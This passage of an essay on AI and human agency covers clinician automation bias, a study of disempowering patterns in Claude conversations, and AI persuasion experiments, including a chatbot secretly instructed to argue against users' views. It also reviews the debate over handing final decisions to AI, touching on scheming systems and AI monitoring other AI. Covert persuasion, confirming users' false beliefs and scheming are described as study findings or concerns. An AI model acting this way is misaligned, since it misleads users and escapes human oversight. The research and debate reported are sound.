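*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of this kind from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that included how to judge AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic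 reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. The errors clearly misled some of the doctors despite their training, but we can't tell whether the flawed advice was worse than none, because every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), an AI system helped doctors much more than it harmed them. The 46 doctors, who worked in dermatology, first answered alone, then saw the system's answer with its sources and could change their minds. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

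When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. These groups are small, and doctors whom the AI had already convinced may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, sources are supposed to help people catch errors, and here they may have made some errors more convincing.

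Time pressure may matter less than the benefits office example suggests. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI to help estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments, they changed a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. They gave up right answers about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, although the pressure seemed to make their errors larger.

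Experience offers some protection against being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists got 79.7% of cases right when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists time to start trusting the system.

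This protection would weaken if doctors lost their skills by relying on AI, and a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that they might. It compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish clinics did without AI, before and after the clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors' workload and mix of patients may also have changed, so this is only moderate evidence that AI caused the drop.

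Better design can reduce the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with planted errors on 72 doctors, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They told half of the doctors how accurate ChatGPT usually was and showed them a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, but they now depended on four AI systems, using three of them to decide when to doubt ChatGPT.

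A person kept in charge of a machine's decisions may add little to them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors in which those who could use a language model scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two later trials in which AI did help doctors, but doctors with AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone. A hospital manager could use such results to argue for removing the doctor from the decision. The argument would be good for written cases, but it is harder to test on real patients, because someone first has to examine them and decide what to write down.

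### What people hand over in private

People also ask AI for advice about their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm from this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers regard a person as disempowered in a situation if the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't his or her own, or acts against his or her own values. Asking for advice or losing a skill doesn't count in itself. By this definition, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing important. Since a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, the researchers mostly counted conversations with the potential to disempower. One Claude model removed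 clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds of harm. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's belief in a government plot, or a user might hand over decisions in many parts of life.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, that rate would mean 76,000 cases a day. The other two kinds were less common, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% in those about software development.

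The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably underestimates, because few people return to tell a chatbot that its advice turned out badly.

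In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trained its models only to please users could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers also tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour much.

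The exact rates are uncertain. In a check against human raters, more than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of the human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the AI could still have confused "moderate" with "severe". The rated conversations became more worrying between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed or the people who rate conversations had. The study also covers private life much better than institutions, so an official who approves 900 recommendations a day without reading them would hardly show up in it.

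### Open and hidden persuasion

If AI can change what people want, it can influence decisions they still make themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

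In another of the experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking to Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and people were bad at spotting the false ones. But among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

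Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people who are using it for other things, rather than people who have agreed to talk about politics. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some people in this second group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

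The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a ballot on the policy, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden arguments by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this study.

About half of the people in the hidden group received an argument because of the secret instructions. The rest never raised a suitable subject, or the chatbot didn't bring up basic income when they did. If the instructions had no effect on anyone else, dividing 0.034 by the 51% they reached gives an effect of about 0.07 on those people. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the arguments must have been much weaker or have worn off. In a typical hidden conversation where basic income came up, the chatbot spent 54 words on it in passing,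 compared with 212 in the open conversation, which was entirely about basic income.

Timing probably explains some of the remaining gap. Velez and colleagues measured opinions straight after the open conversation, when its effect was strongest, but people might have read the hidden arguments weeks before being asked. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening for those arguments in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who received them was 0.14, about two fifths of the open effect. They did this analysis after seeing the data, so it is only suggestive. A company could make its hidden arguments longer and more frequent, but people would be more likely to notice them. Even the mild version made users rate the chatbot as more biased and less worth recommending.

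This is fairly reassuring about secret political influence through everyday chatbots, but less so about AI advisers at work. A minister asks briefing software about policy every day, and the software can present arguments openly, at whatever length the minister will read. That is closer to the open conversation, repeated for years. Neither experiment tested anything like that, and a minister also hears from colleagues, opponents and journalists.

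### Robodebt and Diella

Decisions can pass to software that isn't intelligent. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The scheme took each person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Robodebt would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits, and demand money back.

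Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand. At its peak the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. People had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years before. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based only on averaged income was unlawful. By then it had claimed more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people on that basis. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

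Robodebt is a poor example of machines taking control, because people chose the formula and defended it for years. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, and front-line staff complained about the results. But automation let the government repeat one bad decision hundreds of thousands of times without requiring officials to examine each case, where they could have noticed the mistake. The case also shows that people can take a decision back from a machine, though doing so took four years and depended on the government obeying the courts.

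Albania has given software the title of minister, but apparently not the power to decide. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, would become minister for public procurement. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) says its main task is to assess every bid for a government contract independently, to keep out corruption. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj later told DW there was no public evidence that Diella made decisions on its own. In August 2026, using Diella to help evaluate bids was still only a plan, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

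Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Koha reported that the agency's director and deputy director were under house arrest but had not yet been formally charged. Even if the accusations prove false, the plan has a weakness, because the people who maintain the software can still take bribes. Anyone who could change how Diella scored bids would have more influence than any single official who used to score them.

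### When delegation gives people more control

Handing over decisions can also increase people's control. A health minister who read every hospital's accounts herself would have no time to run the health service. With a thousand civil servants, she can set a national target and find out whether hospitals are meeting it. AI could give a small town, a trade union or a patient the kind of expert help that only governments and large companies can afford now. On this view, the official with 24 seconds per file should be supervising the system instead of nominally making each decision.

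The comparison with expert staff is good, but experts have always been hard to control. Max Weber observed a century ago that a politician facing trained officials is like an amateur facing an expert. Ministers cope partly because officials disagree with one another, talk to journalists and sometimes refuse to do things. AI systems would provide those checks only if someone designed them to, and a thousand copies of one model would probably make the same mistakes. Delegation therefore increases people's control only if they set the goals, can check the results and can take the task back.

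Setting the goals for software is difficult. Suppose a parliament decides who qualifies for disability benefits and has software apply the rules. If the benefits office trains the software to imitate past rulings, the software will copy past prejudices that parliament never voted for. If managers reward it for saving money, it may learn to reject people who are unlikely to appeal.

The office could check the software's results without having anyone read every file. Six of the eight officials could together rule on 72 randomly chosen claims a day, spending half an hour on each, without seeing the software's recommendation. A senior official could then examine every case where they disagreed with the software. After a month they would have covered 1,440 claims, enough to measure a 2% error rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. The other two officials could hear appeals. The office would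 have to admit that nobody reviewed the remaining 99% of rulings before they went out, but officials weren't really reviewing them when they spent 24 seconds on each. This works because a careful person can still tell whether a ruling is right. It would work much less well for a central bank's interest rates, whose effects take a year or two to appear, or for a scientific plan that only another AI system can follow.

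Even with a contract clause that lets it take the task back, the office would need 600 trained officials to read every file again, and it has eight. Airlines face a smaller version of this problem. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. It had found an increase in manual flying errors and thought that constant use of autopilots could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. The six officials who judge claims without the software would get similar practice, and though they are too few to replace the software, they could train the people who would.

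## Should people hand final decisions to a wiser machine?

Some people think a society should openly decide to hand final decisions to AI once AI has become wiser than its citizens. A handover is a deliberate, accepted transfer of final decisions from people to AI, unlike the unplanned drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Nobody decided, for example, that the benefits office should become unable to work without its software. In November 2026 an argument spread from blogs to the national news about whether people at AI companies wanted a handover.

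### The dispute of November 2026

In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo quoted an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expected superintelligence to rule people permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He told her that he would have preferred something else, but that this was much better than everyone dying. Teslo also read a recent essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as favouring a handover to a godlike AI, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. She questioned how anyone could establish that, and couldn't see where most of humanity would get to consent.

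A week later, Dean Ball, who runs a team at OpenAI that studies AI's long-term effects on society, published *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October. It opens with a note that his views are not necessarily OpenAI's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes more and more control of governments and companies. He said people agreed on this because they thought it was inevitable rather than good, and that he despised this consensus. He also argued that believers in it had overestimated the pace of change, since anyone who had foreseen today's AI five or ten years ago would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. But he conceded that if AI-run companies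 began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go.

Citing unnamed sources, Madison Mills of Axios reported on 25 November in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People "familiar with internal discussions" described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had argued in a February interview that people would want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions. He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company slide from several years earlier, disclosed in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic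 spokesperson responded that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills contrasted these views with statements by Anthropic's rivals. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. At a New York Times conference the same month, Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) in Newsweek.

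Amodei responded on X within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, though Axios stood by its report. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that he opposed handing over government but had a more mixed view of automating particular tasks. He thought letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program was clearly desirable in many cases, but that it might make sense to slow automation that disrupted jobs or let AI develop its own successors. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building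 anything different.

The anonymous accounts and the denial can both be true, because the accounts concern some employees and the denial concerns Amodei. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public, and doubted that the slide, which he dates to 2023, had full corporate approval. Connor Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this is one observer's figure and could easily be far off. The executives' statements are weak evidence of what their companies would do, because the companies sell competing products to a public that dislikes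 the idea, and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is useful, but the benefits office's work counts as both. Each ruling on a claim is a task, but 7,200 rulings a day together largely determine how the state treats disabled people.

### Why refusing might cost lives

Supporters of a handover point out that decisions affect people other than those who make them. If a machine demonstrably makes better decisions, keeping them in human hands means accepting avoidable deaths and injuries. Mills reports that Amodei and others think refusing to hand over the decision would then be irrational, or even unethical.

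Their usual example is the self-driving car. Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles its cars had driven without a driver up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in November. Road crashes injured about 2.4 million people in the United States in 2023. If every car had matched Waymo's record, and injuries had fallen in proportion to injury crashes, nearly 2 million of those people would have been unharmed. The true figure would probably be lower, because the analysis is the company's own and Waymo chooses where its cars operate. But even half of that would be an enormous benefit, and it would be hard to persuade an injured cyclist that drivers should keep the right to make their own mistakes.

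The fullest written case for extending this to politics is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) by Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger and former visiting scholar at Forethought. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could be more virtuous than people, because developers can design it to be honest and compassionate, whereas evolution shaped people without regard to morality. AI could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with an intelligence explosion, when people might have only days to settle questions that would normally take them years. Voters already hand power to elected representatives, and Bentham's Bulldog sees a transfer to wise AI as a further step of the same kind.

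Under the proposal, a handover would depend on several conditions. People should have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, such as good behaviour when they could have got away with misbehaving. The systems should have stable preferences but be willing to revise them in response to good arguments. They should also have done well at less important work, such as running a company, and people should first spend a period making the biggest decisions in consultation with them.

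Bentham's Bulldog also guesses that a future not steered by any particular moral values, which human control would probably produce, would be worth less than 10% of one guided by a compromise between reasonable moral theories. The compromise future would in turn be worth less than 10% of the best possible one, so human control would achieve under 1% of the possible value. On those figures, a handover with a 2% chance of reaching the best future would be preferable to human control even if it otherwise achieved nothing. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble. But much of the urgency comes from a guess about the distant future, including what might become of resources in space, and someone deciding who should run hospitals doesn't need to accept that guess.

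### How far government resembles driving

Nearly everyone in a car wants to arrive unhurt, and anyone can count the crashes. Waymo could also test its cars millions of times in ordinary traffic, where a mistake harmed a few people at most. Most importantly, people could check how well the cars drove without relying on the software's own assessment.

Suppose a parliament has 100 million euros to spend on health. A machine predicts that spending it on heart surgery would give patients over 70 a total of 2,000 extra years of life, while spending it on treating rare diseases would give sick children 1,700. Even if both predictions were exactly right, parliament would still have to decide whether a year of life at 75 counts for as much as a year at 5, and its members were elected partly because they disagree about such questions.

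Driving raises questions like this too, but people settle them before the car sets off. Voters and officials decide how fast traffic may pass a school and whether a city centre should have cars at all. They can also restrict cars that have a good safety record. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo said nobody was hurt. A supporter of handovers could argue that the ban will cause injuries by putting people back behind the wheel, and may well be right. But driverless cars, which people cite when arguing for handing over government, still operate under rules set by a human government.

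Supporters can reply that some political goals are better than others. Many people in 1750 saw nothing wrong with slavery, and a wiser adviser would have been right to tell them it was wrong. People today probably hold some beliefs that are just as bad. Bentham's Bulldog therefore wants AI that reflects on moral questions and sometimes reaches conclusions that no person holds.

This may be the best argument for a handover, but it makes the machine's wisdom much harder to demonstrate. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying philosophers on whether AI is better at philosophy than the best people. But philosophers disagree about most of the relevant questions, and they would be least able to judge the cases where the machine had surpassed them. If it concluded that everyone was wrong, people would have to tell whether this was an insight or a fault in its training. Finding its arguments persuasive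 would not show that it was right, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI system's factual claims changed minds whether or not they were true.

But some public decisions are a lot like driving. Everyone wants flood warnings to be early and accurate and ambulances to arrive quickly, and officials can check within days whether they did. The argument from saved lives applies to these decisions with almost full force.

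### Does knowing better give a right to rule?

The philosopher David Estlund thinks that knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers, and that some people know the answers better than others, but he calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A neighbour who is a dietician may know what you should eat, but has no right to take the cake out of your shopping bag. For Estlund, a person may rule others only if there is a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. They would presumably disagree about machines as well. Even if everybody accepted that some AI was wiser than any human being, Americans might not accept its rule if it had been trained in Beijing, and Chinese people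 would be at least as likely to reject one trained in the United States.

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, offers a good reply in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement. Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. A defender of a handover can say that this exception covers choosing a husband but not choosing an interest rate.

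Estlund's own book contains another reply. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who is organising help for the injured orders a passenger to assist. Estlund thinks the passenger must obey even without having agreed to, because it would be wrong to refuse. A superintelligence that could stop a pandemic might have authority over people for the same reason. But the flight attendant's authority lasts only as long as the emergency, and the passenger can see the injured people. The example supports obeying a machine during a disaster much better than it supports letting one govern permanently.

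Jason Brennan rejects Estlund's starting point. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he treats political systems as tools and judges them by how well they work. A vote gives someone a little power over other people, and Brennan argues that those people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions, much as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by a jury that ignored the evidence. He concludes that if rule by the knowledgeable, or "epistocracy", gave better results than democracy, we should adopt it. In one version, citizens state their preferences and take a test of basic political knowledge, and statisticians then estimate what the public would have wanted if everyone had got full marks. A capable AI system could make that estimate far more detailed.

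The best reply to Brennan is that results do matter and democracy produces good ones. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy has suffered a major famine. He explained that in a democracy the press reports hunger and the government fears losing the next election. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2019) estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per head by about 20% over 25 years. Both results are possible even if voters know little about policy, as long as they notice when they are badly off and can vote out the people in charge.

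However, elections achieve much of this by restraining selfish rulers, and an AI with no interests of its own might not need restraining, though the people who built it would. Southern American states used literacy tests for decades to stop Black citizens from voting, and the officials who ran the tests decided who passed. Similarly, whoever trained Brennan's estimating machine would decide what counted as well informed.

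### Decisions that people can't follow

Even a machine with excellent goals might reach its decisions in ways nobody could understand. John Danaher calls rule by such systems "algocracy", and in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) he argues that it undermines legitimacy. A public decision is legitimate partly because the people it binds can help make it and understand the reasons for it. Algorithms often decide well because they find patterns too complicated for people to follow, so a government that relies on them may get better results while losing some of its right to be obeyed. Publishing the code helps if the problem is secrecy, but does little if nobody can understand it. Danaher considers resisting such systems, or keeping them while helping people understand or review them, and doubts that either would fully work.

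People aren't transparent either. A judge who refuses bail gives reasons, but may have been swayed by the defendant's accent, and no one can rerun the hearing with a different accent to check. It is easy to rerun software with one detail of a case changed. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that this could make unfair treatment easier to detect than it is now. I think Danaher's critics have the stronger argument about benefit rulings.

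Rerunning a case helps much less with a decision to go to war, which has no close parallels and in which almost every fact matters.

In *Power and AI* (2022), Seth Lazar argues that whether power exercised through an algorithm is justified depends on what it is used for, how it is used, and who has the right to use it. Good results address only the first. In later work he argues that people who govern with algorithms owe an explanation to the public, as well as to the person whose claim they rejected, because the public has to judge whether it authorised them to govern that way.

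A parliament could vote to authorize a handover, just as parliaments have set up constitutional courts with unelected judges. That answers Lazar's question about who may rule, at least on the day of the vote. The answer weakens over time if later voters can't understand what the machine is doing well enough to decide whether to renew its powers.

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), Garrison Lovely questions the authority of the AI companies themselves. He argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build AGI at all, and that nobody has voted on that. Amodei told CBS in September that he could imagine some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, but said it would take years to arrange.

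Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving AI systems political rights, which looks more democratic. If they are conscious and can be harmed, this would extend a liberal tradition of including those whom earlier generations excluded. They could also become numerous enough to eventually make nearly all the decisions. But a company can copy software, so anyone with enough computers could create enough AI voters to form a majority before the next election.

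### Keeping part of the decision

Many people would prefer something between human control of every decision and a full handover. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that AGI offers no prospect of a bureaucracy without people in any case. A middle arrangement is hard to design because its terms must still work when people can't assess the machine's reasons.

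A legislature could limit an AI system's powers, for instance by letting it move up to 50 million euros a year between hospitals but not close one. The system could stay within that limit and still take 50 million a year from the same hospital until the hospital had to close. Each transfer might have a good medical reason, or the system might have found a way around the rule, and an official who couldn't follow its reasoning wouldn't know which.

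Ball, in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), proposes that high-stakes AI actions affecting bystanders should be traceable to a responsible person or an organisation that people control. An injured person would then have someone to sue, and the organisation would have a reason to be careful, but traceability wouldn't help the organisation recognise a bad decision in advance.

Delegation could also be revocable, as it was when California took Waymo's cars off the freeways. The state could act because a car in a construction closure is plainly in the wrong place. Suppose an AI system in charge of energy policy doubles the price of electricity this year to prevent blackouts in eight years' time. Voters would have to trust the system to leave it in charge, and if they took back control, they might never find out whether it was right. If people revoke the system's powers whenever it does something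 they dislike, they will get only the decisions they would have made anyway and lose most of the benefit of a wiser machine. All this assumes that people could still revoke its powers in practice.

In a more familiar arrangement, people choose the goals and experts decide how to meet them. The British government sets a target for inflation, currently 2%, and since 1997 the Bank of England has chosen the interest rate to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. When inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, members of parliament could question the governor, and economists read the minutes and argued about which votes had been mistaken. An AI system could also write an open letter, but its explanation wouldn't help much if no one could tell whether it was true.

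The way a goal is pursued also affects other things people care about. A higher interest rate hurts people with mortgages and helps people with savings, so the Bank makes some political choices even with a single number to aim at. A goal like "reduce poverty" would leave the machine far more of these choices, such as whether to help many people a little or a few people a lot. Parliament could write more detailed instructions, but it would need to know in advance which choices the machine would face.

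AI could instead advise the people who decide. *Building Political Superintelligence* makes the hopeful case that AI could give everyone a kind of political superintelligence and make representatives more faithful to their voters. Citizens could consult systems from competing companies, and a disagreement would be a useful warning even to a voter who couldn't follow either argument. But that voter would then have to choose an adviser by reputation, as people now choose a newspaper. Agreement would be less reassuring if the systems had learned from much the same data.

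Mowshowitz doubts that any such arrangement would last once superintelligence existed. He argues that every alternative to a handover he has seen is either worse or too unstable to survive, and the only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. One proposal he discusses, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, is for people to stay in control by using aligned AI to monitor other AI and keep misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz says this plan would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak knows of no good way to set one.

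His pessimism is easier to accept for superintelligence than for the systems governments are likely to buy first. The benefits office can still check the software against its daily sample of claims and withdraw it if too many rulings are wrong. Nobody has described an equivalent check for a machine whose best decisions would look like mistakes to every reviewer.

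## Would life lose meaning if people's work were no longer needed?

Some people think life would be worse if machines did the work, even if a public fund paid everyone a good income and people still governed themselves. They think adults get much of their sense of purpose from work that somebody needs. This worry is separate from whether jobs will vanish and whether people will lose political influence.

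### What a job provides besides pay

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who studied unemployment from the 1930s onwards, thought that jobs met needs people rarely think about when they apply. Her list, which Kasy and Lehner (2025) quote in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, includes a structure for one's time, a wider social circle, useful effort shared with others, regular activity and "a recognised place in society". Together with pay, these can be grouped into four things: income, structure and company, status, and the sense of being needed.

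A bus driver, for example, earns 2,400 euros a month. Her shift starts at 5.40, so she goes to bed at ten, and she drinks coffee with the same four colleagues every morning. When strangers ask what she does, she has an answer. If she doesn't turn up, sixty people are late for work.

Money could replace the first of these completely. It could also pay for a choir or an evening class, which would give her company and some structure, though less than a job does, because she could miss sessions without being dismissed. Status is harder to replace, because a payment that everyone receives doesn't set anyone apart. Money also couldn't make her sixty passengers need her once the bus drove itself.

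But people are also needed outside their jobs. If the driver's daughter is ill, she wants her mother with her, and a better-qualified nurse could not take her mother's place. How much people would lose depends on how much of their sense of being needed comes from employers and customers rather than from people who love them.

### Keynes, Arendt, Danaher and Bostrom

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in advanced countries would be four to eight times as rich, and that a fifteen-hour working week would be enough. The prospect frightened him because people had learned to strive and not to enjoy. As evidence, he pointed to rich men's wives, some of whom had nervous breakdowns after wealth took away their traditional tasks. He expected people to learn to live well eventually, and to share the remaining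 work in the meantime. His income forecast was about right, but people still work far more than fifteen hours a week. Either they want more goods than he expected, or they want something from work besides goods.

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt was more pessimistic. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she distinguished labour, the endless effort of staying alive, from work, which makes lasting things such as tables and poems, and from action, which is speaking and acting with others in public life. She believed modern societies had come to judge every activity as a way of earning a living. Automation would then produce "a society of laborers without labor", whose members had lost the only activity they still knew how to value. On this account, automation is dangerous mainly to a society that no longer knows what to do with free time, since one that still valued politics and craftsmanship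 would welcome it.

John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that most paid work is bad for people and that they should welcome the end of it. He worries more that if machines also cure diseases and make discoveries, people will lose the connection between their own efforts and the good things that happen in the world. He considers merging people with machines so that they can keep up, but prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, where people pursue skill and friendship in games and other activities with no outside purpose. Many readers find this trivial. Danaher can reply that a good footballer's life doesn't seem trivial to most people, even though scoring goals has no purpose outside the game.

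In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people lose their jobs, from deep redundancy, in which they lose any need for effort. People without jobs could still bring up children, learn Spanish, grow vegetables and run to stay healthy. Under deep redundancy, these activities would become pointless too, at least as means to an end. A pill would keep people fitter than running, a device would put Spanish straight into the brain, and a machine would be better than the parents at working out how to comfort a child. So the usual advice to people who lose their jobs, to take up something worthwhile, might no longer help.

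Bostrom still thinks such a life could be very good, with enormous pleasure, beauty, and activities people enjoy for their own sake. People could also give one another purposes. If a friend wants you to climb a mountain with him without help, no machine can do it in your place. That purpose seems harder to abandon when it gets difficult than a goal you set yourself to avoid boredom, because your friend would be disappointed.

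AGI, defined earlier as AI able to do nearly all mental work, would cause at most shallow redundancy when combined with good robots. Deep redundancy also requires the ability to alter bodies and brains at will.

### Work nobody would miss

The case against mourning the loss of work is that much of it is useless or unpleasant. The anthropologist David Graeber argued in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) that millions of people do paid work they privately consider pointless. He cited a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37% of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell (2022) checked his theory against a much larger European survey and found that only about 5% of workers rarely or never felt they were doing useful work. The questions differ, since someone can do useful work for an employer without contributing much to the world.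 Even so, 37% looks far too high as an estimate of how many people think their job is pointless.

The evidence that people dislike working is stronger. Alex Bryson and George MacKerron (2017) used a phone app to ask tens of thousands of people in Britain, at random moments, what they were doing and how happy they were. Paid work ranked second to last of 40 activities, above only being ill in bed. Work-related accidents and disease also kill nearly three million people a year, by the International Labour Organization's estimate. Some jobs harm other people too. Marketing cigarettes, for example, helps the company but leaves the public worse off.

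None of this proves that people would be happier without jobs, because someone can be miserable on a given afternoon at work and still be glad, looking back over the year, to have had the job.

### Marienthal, 1931 and 2021

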